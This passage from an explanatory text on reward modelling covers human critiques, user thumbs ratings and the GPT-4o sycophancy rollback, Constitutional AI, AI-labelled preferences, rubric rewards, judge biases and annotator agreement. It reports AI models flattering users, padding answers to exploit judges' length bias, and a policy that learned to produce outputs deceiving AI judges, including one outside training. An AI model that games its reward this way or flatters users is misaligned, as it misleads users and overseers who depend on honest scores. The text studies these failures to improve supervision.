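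To give a correction, an annotator edits the answer. If she changes only "50 mg" to "5 mg", the developer gets a comparison between two answers with the same tone and nearly the same length, so the reward model has little to learn from except the dose. However, she has to know the right dose to correct the answer, whereas to compare two answers she only has to recognise the better one.

A written critique gives the reason for a choice. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested what such reasons add to the training of generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually reward these models for picking the same answer as the human, but with only two options, a model can often do this for bad reasons. In one example, a human prefers answer A about the French Revolution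 because answer B contains historical errors. The model also chooses A, but writes that both answers are factually correct and that A is better organised. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong general model, gave a flawed critique in 26% of the cases where it chose correctly.

Wang and colleagues changed the reward as follows:

- 0 if the model picks the wrong answer
- 1 if it picks the right answer but its main arguments don't match the human's
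- 1 + λ if it picks the right answer and its main arguments match, where λ is a bonus between 0 and 1

An AI judge decides whether a critique's main arguments match those in a human critique. In a check on 49 examples, GPT-5 mini judged the soundness of critiques correctly 49% of the time by itself and 86% of the time when it made this comparison.

The bonus also provides a training signal when every choice in a GRPO group is right, since the rewards would otherwise all be equal. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a small bonus has the same effect in such a group as a large one.

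The critiques improved the reward model's accuracy on all seven test sets, by between 0.4 and 3.2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report that average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the seven scores they list for the improved model average 63.4%, so the gain is probably 1.9 points. They then used each reward model to train a policy. AI judges preferred the policy trained with critiques in 52% of comparisons and the other policy in 39%, and the rest were ties. The first policy's answers were also shorter. No people judged the answers, so the result shows only that other language models preferred them.

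Critiques are expensive, and only one of the datasets in the main experiment had them. Giving the bonus on that dataset alone did worse than giving no bonus. Wang and colleagues instead trained a second model to predict the bonus for pairs without critiques, and kept updating this model as the reward model changed. In one of their tests, this did about as well as having human critiques for every pair.

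The wording and layout of the question can matter as much as the type of feedback. Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, needed to know how far a robot had got with its task at each moment of a video. Twelve annotators labelled 100 recordings in total, using four interfaces, and two further reviewers checked each annotation:

| What annotators did | Accepted without revision | Minutes per minute of video |
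|---|---|---|
| Gave numerical progress scores | 76% | 2.6 |
| Marked where the robot did badly or lost ground | 90% | 1.4 |
| Marked where each subtask ended | 96% | 1.1 |
| Marked both | 90% | 1.5 |

With the last interface, a program calculates the percentages. If a robot building a model aeroplane has finished six of nine subtasks and is halfway through inserting a screw, its progress is 6.5/9, or 72%. If it drops the screw, its progress falls to 6/9, or 67%. The annotator only has to notice that the screw fell, which is much easier than deciding whether the job is now 67% or 61% complete.

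Marking subtasks alone was quicker and produced more accepted annotations, but it missed dropped screws. Acceptance also means only that an annotation followed the protocol, which may itself be poor. Cao and colleagues got better evidence by retraining RoboMeter, an existing robot reward model, on the new labels. On the aeroplane task, RoboMeter then scored the better of two moments higher 84% of the time, compared with 64% when they trained it on its original type of label.

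### Users as supervisors: the GPT-4o update

Users supply feedback in enormous quantities, for free and on the questions they ask in practice. They usually give one answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This rating is coarse and, like a comparison, comes without a reason, so a user may have given a thumbs-up because she liked being told she was right. Users also rate answers to their own prompts. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also rate the answer, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them.

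OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. The company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

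This can happen without anyone changing the primary signal. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the user signal 20%, the frank answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, it trails by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points, and training favours flattery.

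How much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the change is uncertain. The update also included fresher data and changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Retraining the model without the ratings would have measured their contribution, but OpenAI published no such experiment.

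OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the problem. The model did well on the standard test sets, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. The company also tried the model on a small number of users, comparing it with the old one on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and those users seemed to like it. This was weak evidence, because a model trained partly to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them, even where the users' approval is mistaken.

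OpenAI's specialists came closest to catching the fault. Experienced model designers talk to each new model at length before its release, and some reported that this one "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for, and some were more worried about changes in tone. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers from users and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

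OpenAI said it would change its pre-release checks by adding sycophancy tests, treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when user tests look good, and giving more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial phase for volunteers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, OpenAI turned to the reward, blaming too much focus on short-term feedback and promising to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It didn't say in either account whether it had removed the thumbs signal, or how it would measure long-term satisfaction, which a click made seconds after reading an answer can't capture.

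## AI judges, written principles and rubrics

A developer who wants to discourage flattery can write an instruction against it and have an AI judge apply the instruction to every answer, for much less than annotators would cost. The judge may compare answers using general principles, replace annotators in ordinary comparisons, or score each answer against a checklist.

### Constitutional AI

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels about harm with roughly ten written principles, which they called a constitution. They started from a model that human feedback had trained only to be helpful, so it tended to comply with harmful requests. The first stage teaches a model better answers by example:

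1. The helpful model answers a prompt that crowd workers wrote to provoke it. Asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The program shows the model a principle and asks what is wrong with the answer. The model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. The program asks for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against the idea.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with principles drawn at random.
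5. The researchers train a pretrained model on the original prompts and the final rewrites.

The second stage produces the reward:

1. The model from the first stage writes two answers to a harmful prompt.
2. A language model receives the prompt, both answers and one principle as a multiple-choice question, and picks the better answer.
3. The researchers combine these picks with human comparisons about helpfulness and fit one reward model to both.
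4. They train the policy against that reward model.

People therefore still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The developers can change the standard for harm by editing a principle and rerunning the labelling, without hiring anybody. Outsiders can also read all ten principles, which nobody could do with tens of thousands of labels. In Coyne's terms, the judge extends the designers' own view. The researchers admitted that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a wider group should choose them in future.

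Crowd workers compared the finished models and found those trained on AI labels less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human labels. The comparison wasn't quite fair to the models trained on human labels. The crowd workers who labelled the earlier data had rewarded evasive answers, but the researchers told the new evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The evaluators therefore marked those models down for behaviour their training labels had encouraged. The result shows that AI labels can train a model to follow a written instruction, but not that they work better than human labels collected under the same instruction.

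### AI-labelled preferences

A year later, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Anthropic had not done. The researchers trained one reward model on human preferences and another on the preferences of PaLM 2 Large, then a leading Google model, and used each to train a policy.

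The judge received instructions, a text and two candidate answers. The researchers trained the reward model on the probabilities the judge gave to "1" and "2" as its next token, such as 0.6 and 0.4. These probabilities resemble the 70–30 vote splits that Halpern and colleagues wanted to preserve, but they reflect one model's uncertainty rather than disagreement among people.

Human evaluators compared both policies with a baseline that had had no reinforcement learning:

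| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

Evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, so neither was clearly better. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

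This was good evidence for its time, because people judged the final outputs. But the models are now several generations old, and all the reward models were built on the smallest version of PaLM 2. A small reward model may not capture the difference between good labels and slightly worse ones, which would make the two sources look more alike than they are.

The researchers also tried leaving out the reward model. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average rating weighted by the judge's probabilities, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A judge split evenly between 7 and 8 gives 7.5 before rescaling. This avoids the problem that fitted reward models become less accurate as the policy moves away from the outputs they were trained on. A judge apparently doesn't have to write better than the policy to improve it. For helpful replies, the judge and the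 starting policy were the same model, and evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time.

### Rubrics as rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge to work out what matters in a particular case, whereas a rubric spells that out. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, describes Constitutional AI as an early step from overall verdicts towards explicit criteria that a judge can check one at a time.

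Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller to take, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose | 5 | Yes |
| Warns against combining it with alcohol | 3 | No |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes |

The score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight: (5 + 1) / (5 + 3 + 1) = 6/9, or about 0.67.

An answer with the wrong dose that met the other two criteria would score 4/9. That is rightly lower, but GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group. If all four answers in a group have the wrong dose and score 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 and 1/9, the first two receive advantages of +1. Training then reinforces dangerous answers because they include a warning about alcohol. A developer could prevent this by giving zero to any answer that fails an essential criterion.

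*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the method at Scale AI on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. OpenAI models drafted a rubric for each question, averaging about 7.5 criteria, from a reference answer. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the responses. In the "explicit" version, the judge checks each criterion and a program adds up the weights, as above. In the "implicit" version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10. The implicit version did better overall, but developers can't see how the judge weighed the criteria.

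In the explicit version, criteria about pitfalls have to describe the good behaviour, because an answer earns credit for satisfying them. One published example begins "Does not mention the risks", which, read literally, gives credit to an answer that leaves the warning out.

To find out what the rubrics contributed, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and tested them on 1,000 others:

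| What the judge worked from during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric drafted without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric drafted from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone produced about two thirds of the total gain, so much of the benefit came from giving the judge the content of a good answer, whatever the format. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than those drafted by a machine with access to a reference answer. The weights may not matter much either, since removing the importance labels in another test raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. HealthBench itself uses rubrics, which probably favours policies trained on them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the best rubric method beat simple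 AI marking by only 7% in relative terms, compared with as much as 31% on HealthBench.

A bad rubric can make an AI judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose between 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a hard test covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with rubrics that a model had drafted from the prompt alone. Their improved procedure drafts criteria after looking at eight sample answers and splits any criterion that more than two of them meet into narrower ones, so "discusses dosage" might be narrowed to the maximum daily dose. It then discards criteria that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's, removes duplicates, and gives less weight to criteria that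 tend to be met together. Accuracy rose to 73.3%. Discarding criteria that favour the weaker model assumes that the stronger model's answers are better, so the procedure could remove a criterion for something the stronger model does badly.

### The case for replacing human judges

The usual argument for replacing human judges with AI judges is that an AI judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another, and that agreement with people is what makes a supervisor good. If both premises are true, a developer loses nothing by using the cheaper AI judge.

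On ordinary preferences, AI judges agree with people roughly as often as people agree with one another. Shen and colleagues report that GPT-4o, without a rubric, matched the human choice on 67.1% of pairs in a large set of votes from the website Chatbot Arena. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 72% of the time, though on different material. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer judges presumably do better.

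However, measured agreement depends on which pairs are tested. When Lee and colleagues measured how well AI labels for summaries matched human ones, they kept only pairs on which the annotator had been highly confident, which left out the close calls. GPT-4o scored 55.6% on JudgeBench, barely above guessing, so agreement on everyday requests is weak evidence of agreement on hard ones.

AI judges also differ from one another. In *Autorubric*, which presents a toolkit for rubric scoring, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash check research reports against the same criteria, and the two models gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time. It is therefore too vague to describe a supervisor only as "an AI judge" or "a human".

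The errors behind these disagreements follow some known patterns, which do different amounts of damage in training.

*Position bias* is favouring an answer because of where it appears. Lee and colleagues found it especially in smaller models. They had the judge compare each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. If answer A gets 80% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, its label is 60%. A judge that always picks the first answer gives every pair a 50% label, which is useless but favours neither answer. When the order is balanced or randomised, position bias mostly wastes labels, because the policy can't control where its answer appears.

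*Length bias* is more dangerous because the policy controls how much it writes. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, October 2026), a rubric study, reports that training with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the judge raised the share of a model's medical answers that reached a 4,000-character limit from 4% to 97%. This may be partly because judges miss padding. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash classify the length of chatbot replies, it identified 70% of those labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long. Human labels have a similar effect, since both of Lee's policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline. In the rubric study, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the share of answers at the limit from 43% to 0.2%, and the test score rose slightly.

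*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to overrate text written by itself or a closely related model. It matters most when comparing different models. In GRPO training, all the answers in a group come from one policy, so subtracting the group mean removes any bonus that applies equally to all of them. It would not remove a bonus for the answers closest to the judge's own style.

The rubric study found a related problem in testing. When GLM-5.3-Flash regraded answers first graded by GPT-4o mini, a model from a different developer, the score of the policy trained with GPT-4o as its judge fell from 33.5% to 28.5%. The score of the policy trained with a DeepSeek judge fell only from 33.8% to 33.2%. All the answers came from a small Qwen model, so this isn't self-preference in the strict sense, but it does suggest that a judge overrates a policy trained with a judge from the same developer. Judges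 don't always favour their own developer's systems, though. In the test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Google's research system led OpenAI's by 0.04 when Gemini was the judge and by 0.07 when Claude was.

An AI judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make a different kind of mistake. Suppose people pick the better answer 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Two people then agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. An AI judge that is wrong on exactly the 20% of pairs where the worse answer is longer also agrees with a person on 68% of pairs. Collecting more human votes on each pair averages out the human mistakes, but rerunning the AI judge repeats its mistakes, and the policy can learn to exploit them by writing longer answers.

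When annotators have the authority to decide, an AI judge also does not gain that authority by agreeing with them. A model that predicted every vote of a representative panel would save the panel time, but nobody would have consented to be bound by the model.

### An experiment with reasoning judges

A judge that agrees closely with the standard on existing answers must keep agreeing with it while a policy searches for answers that score well. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026). They asked whether judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score train better policies than judges that give the score at once.

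The researchers needed a standard that could score hundreds of thousands of answers, so they used gpt-oss-120b as the "gold" judge. It gave each answer a score from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The judges without reasoning learned to predict the score. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and scores, and were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded them for coming close to the gold score.

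The researchers then trained three policies on rewards from each small judge, using GRPO with no KL penalty. The policies were based on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. At this stage, the gold judge only scored the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts, so that the researchers could compare each policy's scores from its own judge with its scores from the gold judge.

Policies trained with the judges without reasoning eventually earned almost perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the gold judge rose for a time and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

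Policies trained with the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters did very well on both measures. Their gold scores climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then shot up. (With a reasoning judge of only 1.7 billion parameters, the gold scores still fell, though less badly.)

The judges' agreement with the gold judge, measured before any policy training, would not have predicted this. On the scale below, 100 means perfect agreement:

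| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |

The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge less than either of the 14B judges did, yet the policies trained with it scored far higher. This is hard to reconcile with the second premise of the argument for substitution. Rubrics written by the gold judge raised agreement with it but did not change how the policies scored. Access to the gold judge's reasoning did affect those scores. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens before scoring also trained stronger policies than those that wrote 200 or 43.

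The researchers read about 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that they weren't good answers, despite the apparent success of reasoning judges so far. The policy had learned to consistently produce outputs that deceive AI judges. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions to warn it about the pattern, but the outputs still fooled it.

The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% there, above two far more capable models, Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o4-mini (79.8%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general prompts. But a second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers instead of scoring them, reached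 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the general prompts by similar means. The two Qwen policies trained with the scoring judges didn't transfer as well to the benchmark.

My reading of these results would be that the reasoning judges copied their teacher too well.

The reasoning judges had learned how the gold judge reasons, so they probably shared its weaknesses, and a policy that learned to exploit one also exploited the other. The judges without reasoning had different weaknesses, and the gold judge could detect when a policy exploited them. If this explanation is right, the gold scores exposed the cruder failure but hid the more sophisticated one, which was found only because people read the outputs. A shorter run might not have revealed it, since the jump in scores came so late.

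The policies in the experiment were small, and the researchers published no systematic human grading of the outputs. Policies trained with a reasoning judge may not all end up this way, but the experiment shows that a high score from a strong AI judge, even one kept out of training, isn't enough to establish that a policy has improved.

### Choosing and combining judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues suggest using several judges, among other remedies. Liu, Harrington and colleagues tried this in the October rubric study, after first measuring how much the choice of a single judge matters. They trained the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same rubrics and changed only the judge. HealthBench scores ranged from 29.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 33.9% with GPT-4o mini, compared with 25.7% before training. This 4.3-point spread is slightly larger than the 3.9-point gain from training with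 Flash-Lite. On GPQA Diamond, scores ranged from 34.5% to 40.6%.

Their ensemble combines two judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o mini, in three steps:

1. Each judge rates the answer from 1 to 5. The program reads the probability that the judge gives to each rating and calculates the mean and the variance.
2. Each judge gets a weight of 1 / (1 + variance), so a confident judge counts for more. The reward is the weighted average of the two means, divided by 5.
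3. If the two means differ by more than a set threshold (1.2 points for medicine), the program replaces the reward with the average for the rest of the group. The answer's advantage is then zero, and it has no direct effect on training.

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a score of 4, and the other splits its probability evenly between 2 and 4. The first has a mean of 4, a variance of 0 and a weight of 1. The second has a mean of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The weighted average is (4 + 1.5) / 1.5 = 3.67, so the reward is 0.73. The means are only 1 point apart, so the answer is kept.

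The ensemble scored 36.4% on HealthBench, against 33.9% for the best single judge, and it also came first when GLM-5.3-Flash regraded the answers. Averaging alone didn't help a different pair, Gemini and DeepSeek, which scored 30.7%, between the scores of its two members. The pair scored 34.7% once the program dropped the answers they disagreed about. On GPQA Diamond, the ensemble beat the best single judge by 0.6 points, a difference that was not statistically significant.

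The medical results may be partly due to chance. For the averaged pair, dropping 2% of answers lowered the score on a 1,000-question subset from 31.4% to 27.3%, while dropping 5% raised it to 33.0%. Scores probably vary a good deal between training runs, since such a small change in the threshold is unlikely to explain that difference. The reported confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between runs. Repeated runs would show how much of the 4.3-point spread between judges is real.

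Dropping disputed answers also discards useful verdicts. One question was whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the rubric required the answer to say that they should not. The policy's answer was that overriding her could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek judge rated it 1.96. The DeepSeek judge had applied the rubric correctly, but the program threw out both ratings. In four more runs, GPT-4o mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the dropped cases, so most of the disagreement came from GPT-4o mini being more lenient.

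An ensemble also can't detect an error that its members share. The Llama policy in the Meta and Yale experiment fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, so a panel of the two might have approved its outputs unanimously.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

A developer could send disputed cases to a person instead of dropping them. Constitutional AI combines human and AI feedback more simply, by having people judge helpfulness and a model judge harm. Lee and colleagues trained on human and AI labels together and got no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining them might work. In their statistical survey, Liu, Shi and Sun cite work by Xia and colleagues (2026) on using a small set of good human labels alongside plentiful but biased AI labels, with guarantees about recovering human preferences.

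An invented example shows why it matters which cases people label. Two AI judges label 10,000 pairs. They agree on 8,000, and their shared verdict is right 95% of the time. On the 2,000 where they disagree, the developer follows the better judge, which is right 60% of the time. Overall accuracy is 88%. The developer can afford 2,000 human labels, each with an 85% chance of being right. If people label the disputed pairs, overall accuracy rises to 93%. If they label 2,000 pairs chosen at random instead, it falls to 87.4%, because the AI labels they replace are, on average, slightly more accurate than the human ones.

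The example may overstate how well human annotators would do, since pairs that divide AI judges may be difficult for people too. Routing also depends on a sign that the AI is unsure, such as disagreement between judges or a probability near 50%. Rao and Callison-Burch let the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and a developer could also use that answer to decide when to ask a person.

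None of these signs reveals a mistake the AI makes confidently. In the example, 400 of the 8,000 undisputed labels are wrong, and no person sees them. If most of them favour long answers, the policy can learn to write long answers. The developer therefore has to check some undisputed pairs as well. In a random sample of 200, annotators who are right 85% of the time would disagree with the AI on about 37 pairs, but the AI would be wrong on only eight or nine of those. Finding the AI's errors takes a more careful second look at the disputed pairs, preferably by somebody who knows the subject.

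## Reliability, agreement and models of annotator error

The 85% accuracy of the human annotators in that example was an assumption. Developers seldom have an answer key to check it against, so they report something easier to measure, usually how often annotators agree, and treat it as a sign of quality. This runs together four different properties:

| Property | How to measure it | How the measurement can mislead |
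|---|---|---|
| Repeating oneself (reliability) | Show the same person the same pair again later | Someone who always picks the longer answer scores perfectly |
| Agreeing with others | Show several people the same pair | Shared mistakes raise the score |
| Being right (competence) | Compare with a trusted answer | For matters of taste, there may be no such answer |
| Having a settled preference | Ask again at another time, in other words and in another order | A fixed habit looks like a preference |

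*Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025), a study of automated data analysis, had four experienced annotators make comparisons and took their high agreement as evidence that human preferences are stable. But if each annotator judges a comparison only once, their agreement doesn't show whether any of them would make the same choice a week later.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which ten participants compared pairs of answers and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that difference could be chance. If each participant favoured one answer in every pair and picked it 80% of the time, they would repeat their choice 68% of the time. Even a reward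 model that always predicted the favoured answer would then match only 80% of the recorded choices.

Giving the same verdict repeatedly can still be a useful sign that a judge is right. For *CompOrca* (2026), an AI judge decided five times whether each answer in a training dataset complied with its request. Unanimous verdicts matched human labels 97.2% of the time. But when the judge voted three to two for "compliant", the human label was "non-compliant" in about 60% of cases. The judge was biased towards "compliant" on doubtful answers, and majority voting didn't remove this bias.

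### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

*Raw agreement* is the share of cases on which two annotators give the same answer. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two annotators would agree if each kept their overall proportions of "yes" and "no" but assigned those answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

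Suppose two annotators answer yes/no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". Each is right 75% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 56.25% of questions and both are wrong on 6.25%, so they agree 62.5% of the time. Chance would give 50%, so kappa is 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25. Despite this low kappa, a majority vote of three such annotators is right 84% of the time, because all three are right on 42.2% of questions and exactly two are right on another 42.2%.

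Inferring accuracy from agreement is riskier. Annotators who are each right only 25% of the time also agree 62.5% of the time, so the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether they are mostly right or mostly wrong.

Kappa can also be very low when agreement is almost perfect. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs in a quality check and the other accepted 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but kappa was 0, because an annotator who approved every pair without reading it would have agreed just as often. On another question, where the answers were split roughly evenly, 99.25% agreement gave a kappa of 0.985. The quality check contained too few bad pairs to show whether the annotators could spot one, so the kappa of 0 doesn't mean that they were careless.

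Neither statistic detects a shared misconception. If three annotators all believe that antibiotics cure flu, they will agree on every pair of answers that depends on this belief, with a kappa of 1 if their choices include both A and B. Their majority will be wrong every time, and adding people with the same belief won't help. If the annotators in the worked example share a misconception about only a tenth of the questions, their agreement rises from 62.5% to 66.3% while their accuracy falls from 75% to 67.5%. In the study by Bai and colleagues, many crowd workers made the same error, often preferring answers with broken web links.

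### Agreement rates from 2022 to 2026

Recent projects asked annotators for different kinds of judgement. *TaP* (2025) used people and language models to label preference data. *SHARD* (2026) had three Mechanical Turk workers compare each of 50 pairs of answers to safety-test prompts. *CompOrca*'s two annotators followed a fixed codebook.

| Study | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
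| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Screened labellers with one another | 72.6% |
| The same study | Unscreened labellers with one another | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Researchers with crowd workers | About 63% |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Human annotators with one another | Nearly 80% |
| *HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025 | Annotators with one another, after filtering | Weighted kappa 0.89 |
| *SHARD*, 2026 | Crowd workers on which answer was more helpful | Kappa 0.48 |
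| *CompOrca*, 2026 | Two annotators on whether an answer complied | 96.7%, kappa 0.93 |

These figures aren't evidence that annotators have improved since 2022. OpenAI's screening favoured people who agreed with its researchers, yet the unscreened group agreed with one another more often. Agreement also depends heavily on how difficult the pairs are. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of the cases they had discussed. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also spread one person's mistake to the others.

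The number of options affects raw agreement too. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* reports that its researchers agreed about 60% of the time when choosing among four outputs, while researchers in the later summarisation study agreed 73% of the time when choosing between two. Corrected for chance rates of 25% and 50%, the figures are nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.46.

The 0.89 for *HelpSteer3-Preference* needs more caution because the researchers calculated it after removing much of the disagreement. Three to five people rated each pair. The researchers kept the three ratings that were closest together and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. If five people chose between A and B by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the three most similar votes would turn pure guessing into perfect agreement. The actual ratings had six levels, so the effect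 was weaker, but the researchers credit the filtering with part of the high score. For the dataset's predecessor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial annotations and 0.706 after the vendor's quality checks.

Weighted kappa penalises large gaps on the rating scale more than small ones, so it treats a disagreement between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" as no worse than one between "A much better" and "A slightly better". However, a reward model trained only on which answer won would receive opposite labels in the first case and identical labels in the second.

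High agreement among AI judges, like agreement among people, could reflect accuracy or shared mistakes. Language models in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers scored 900 assistant responses. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the workers' average more closely than individual workers agreed with the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect). The researchers said crowd workers were not a source of ground truth, and they tended to side with o3 when they inspected disagreements.

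### The rationality parameter

To allow for mistakes when fitting a reward model, a developer needs a model of how annotators make them. A common choice adds a *rationality parameter*, β, to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(β(r_A − r_B))

(This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty, which is also written β.) At β = 0, an annotator chooses between the answers at random. With a score gap of 1, an annotator picks the better answer 62% of the time at β = 0.5, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

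One annotator's choices aren't enough to determine β. If she prefers A 88% of the time, the formula implies that β times the score gap equals 2. She could be a careful judge of similar answers, with a β of 2 and a gap of 1, or a less careful judge of more different answers, with a β of 1 and a gap of 2. More comparisons from her won't show which is true, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged.

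Developers usually fix β at 1, so an annotator's carelessness shrinks the fitted reward gaps. If the annotator's true β is 0.5 and the true gap is 1, the fitted gap will be 0.5. At a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the trained policy will then favour the better answer by e⁵, or about 150 to 1, instead of the 22,000 to 1 from a gap of 1. GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so uniform shrinkage cancels out of its advantages.

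A second annotator makes it possible to estimate relative carelessness. If one person prefers A 88% of the time and another 73%, their log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the first has twice the β of the second. This holds only if they share rewards. If the second person likes B more than the first does, that difference in taste appears in the model as a lack of rationality.

The formula also assumes that mistakes become very rare when the gap is large. This assumption fails for an annotator who stops reading and clicks at random on a tenth of her pairs. She gets half of those wrong, which is 5% of all her pairs, however obvious the better answer is.

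### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

The Dawid-Skene method, which dates from 1979, estimates each annotator's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among them. It assumes that every case has a true answer and that, once that answer is fixed, annotators make their mistakes independently. The standard procedure is:

1. Take the share of votes for each answer as a provisional probability that it is true.
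2. Use these probabilities to estimate how often each annotator says "yes" when the truth is "yes", and how often when it is "no".
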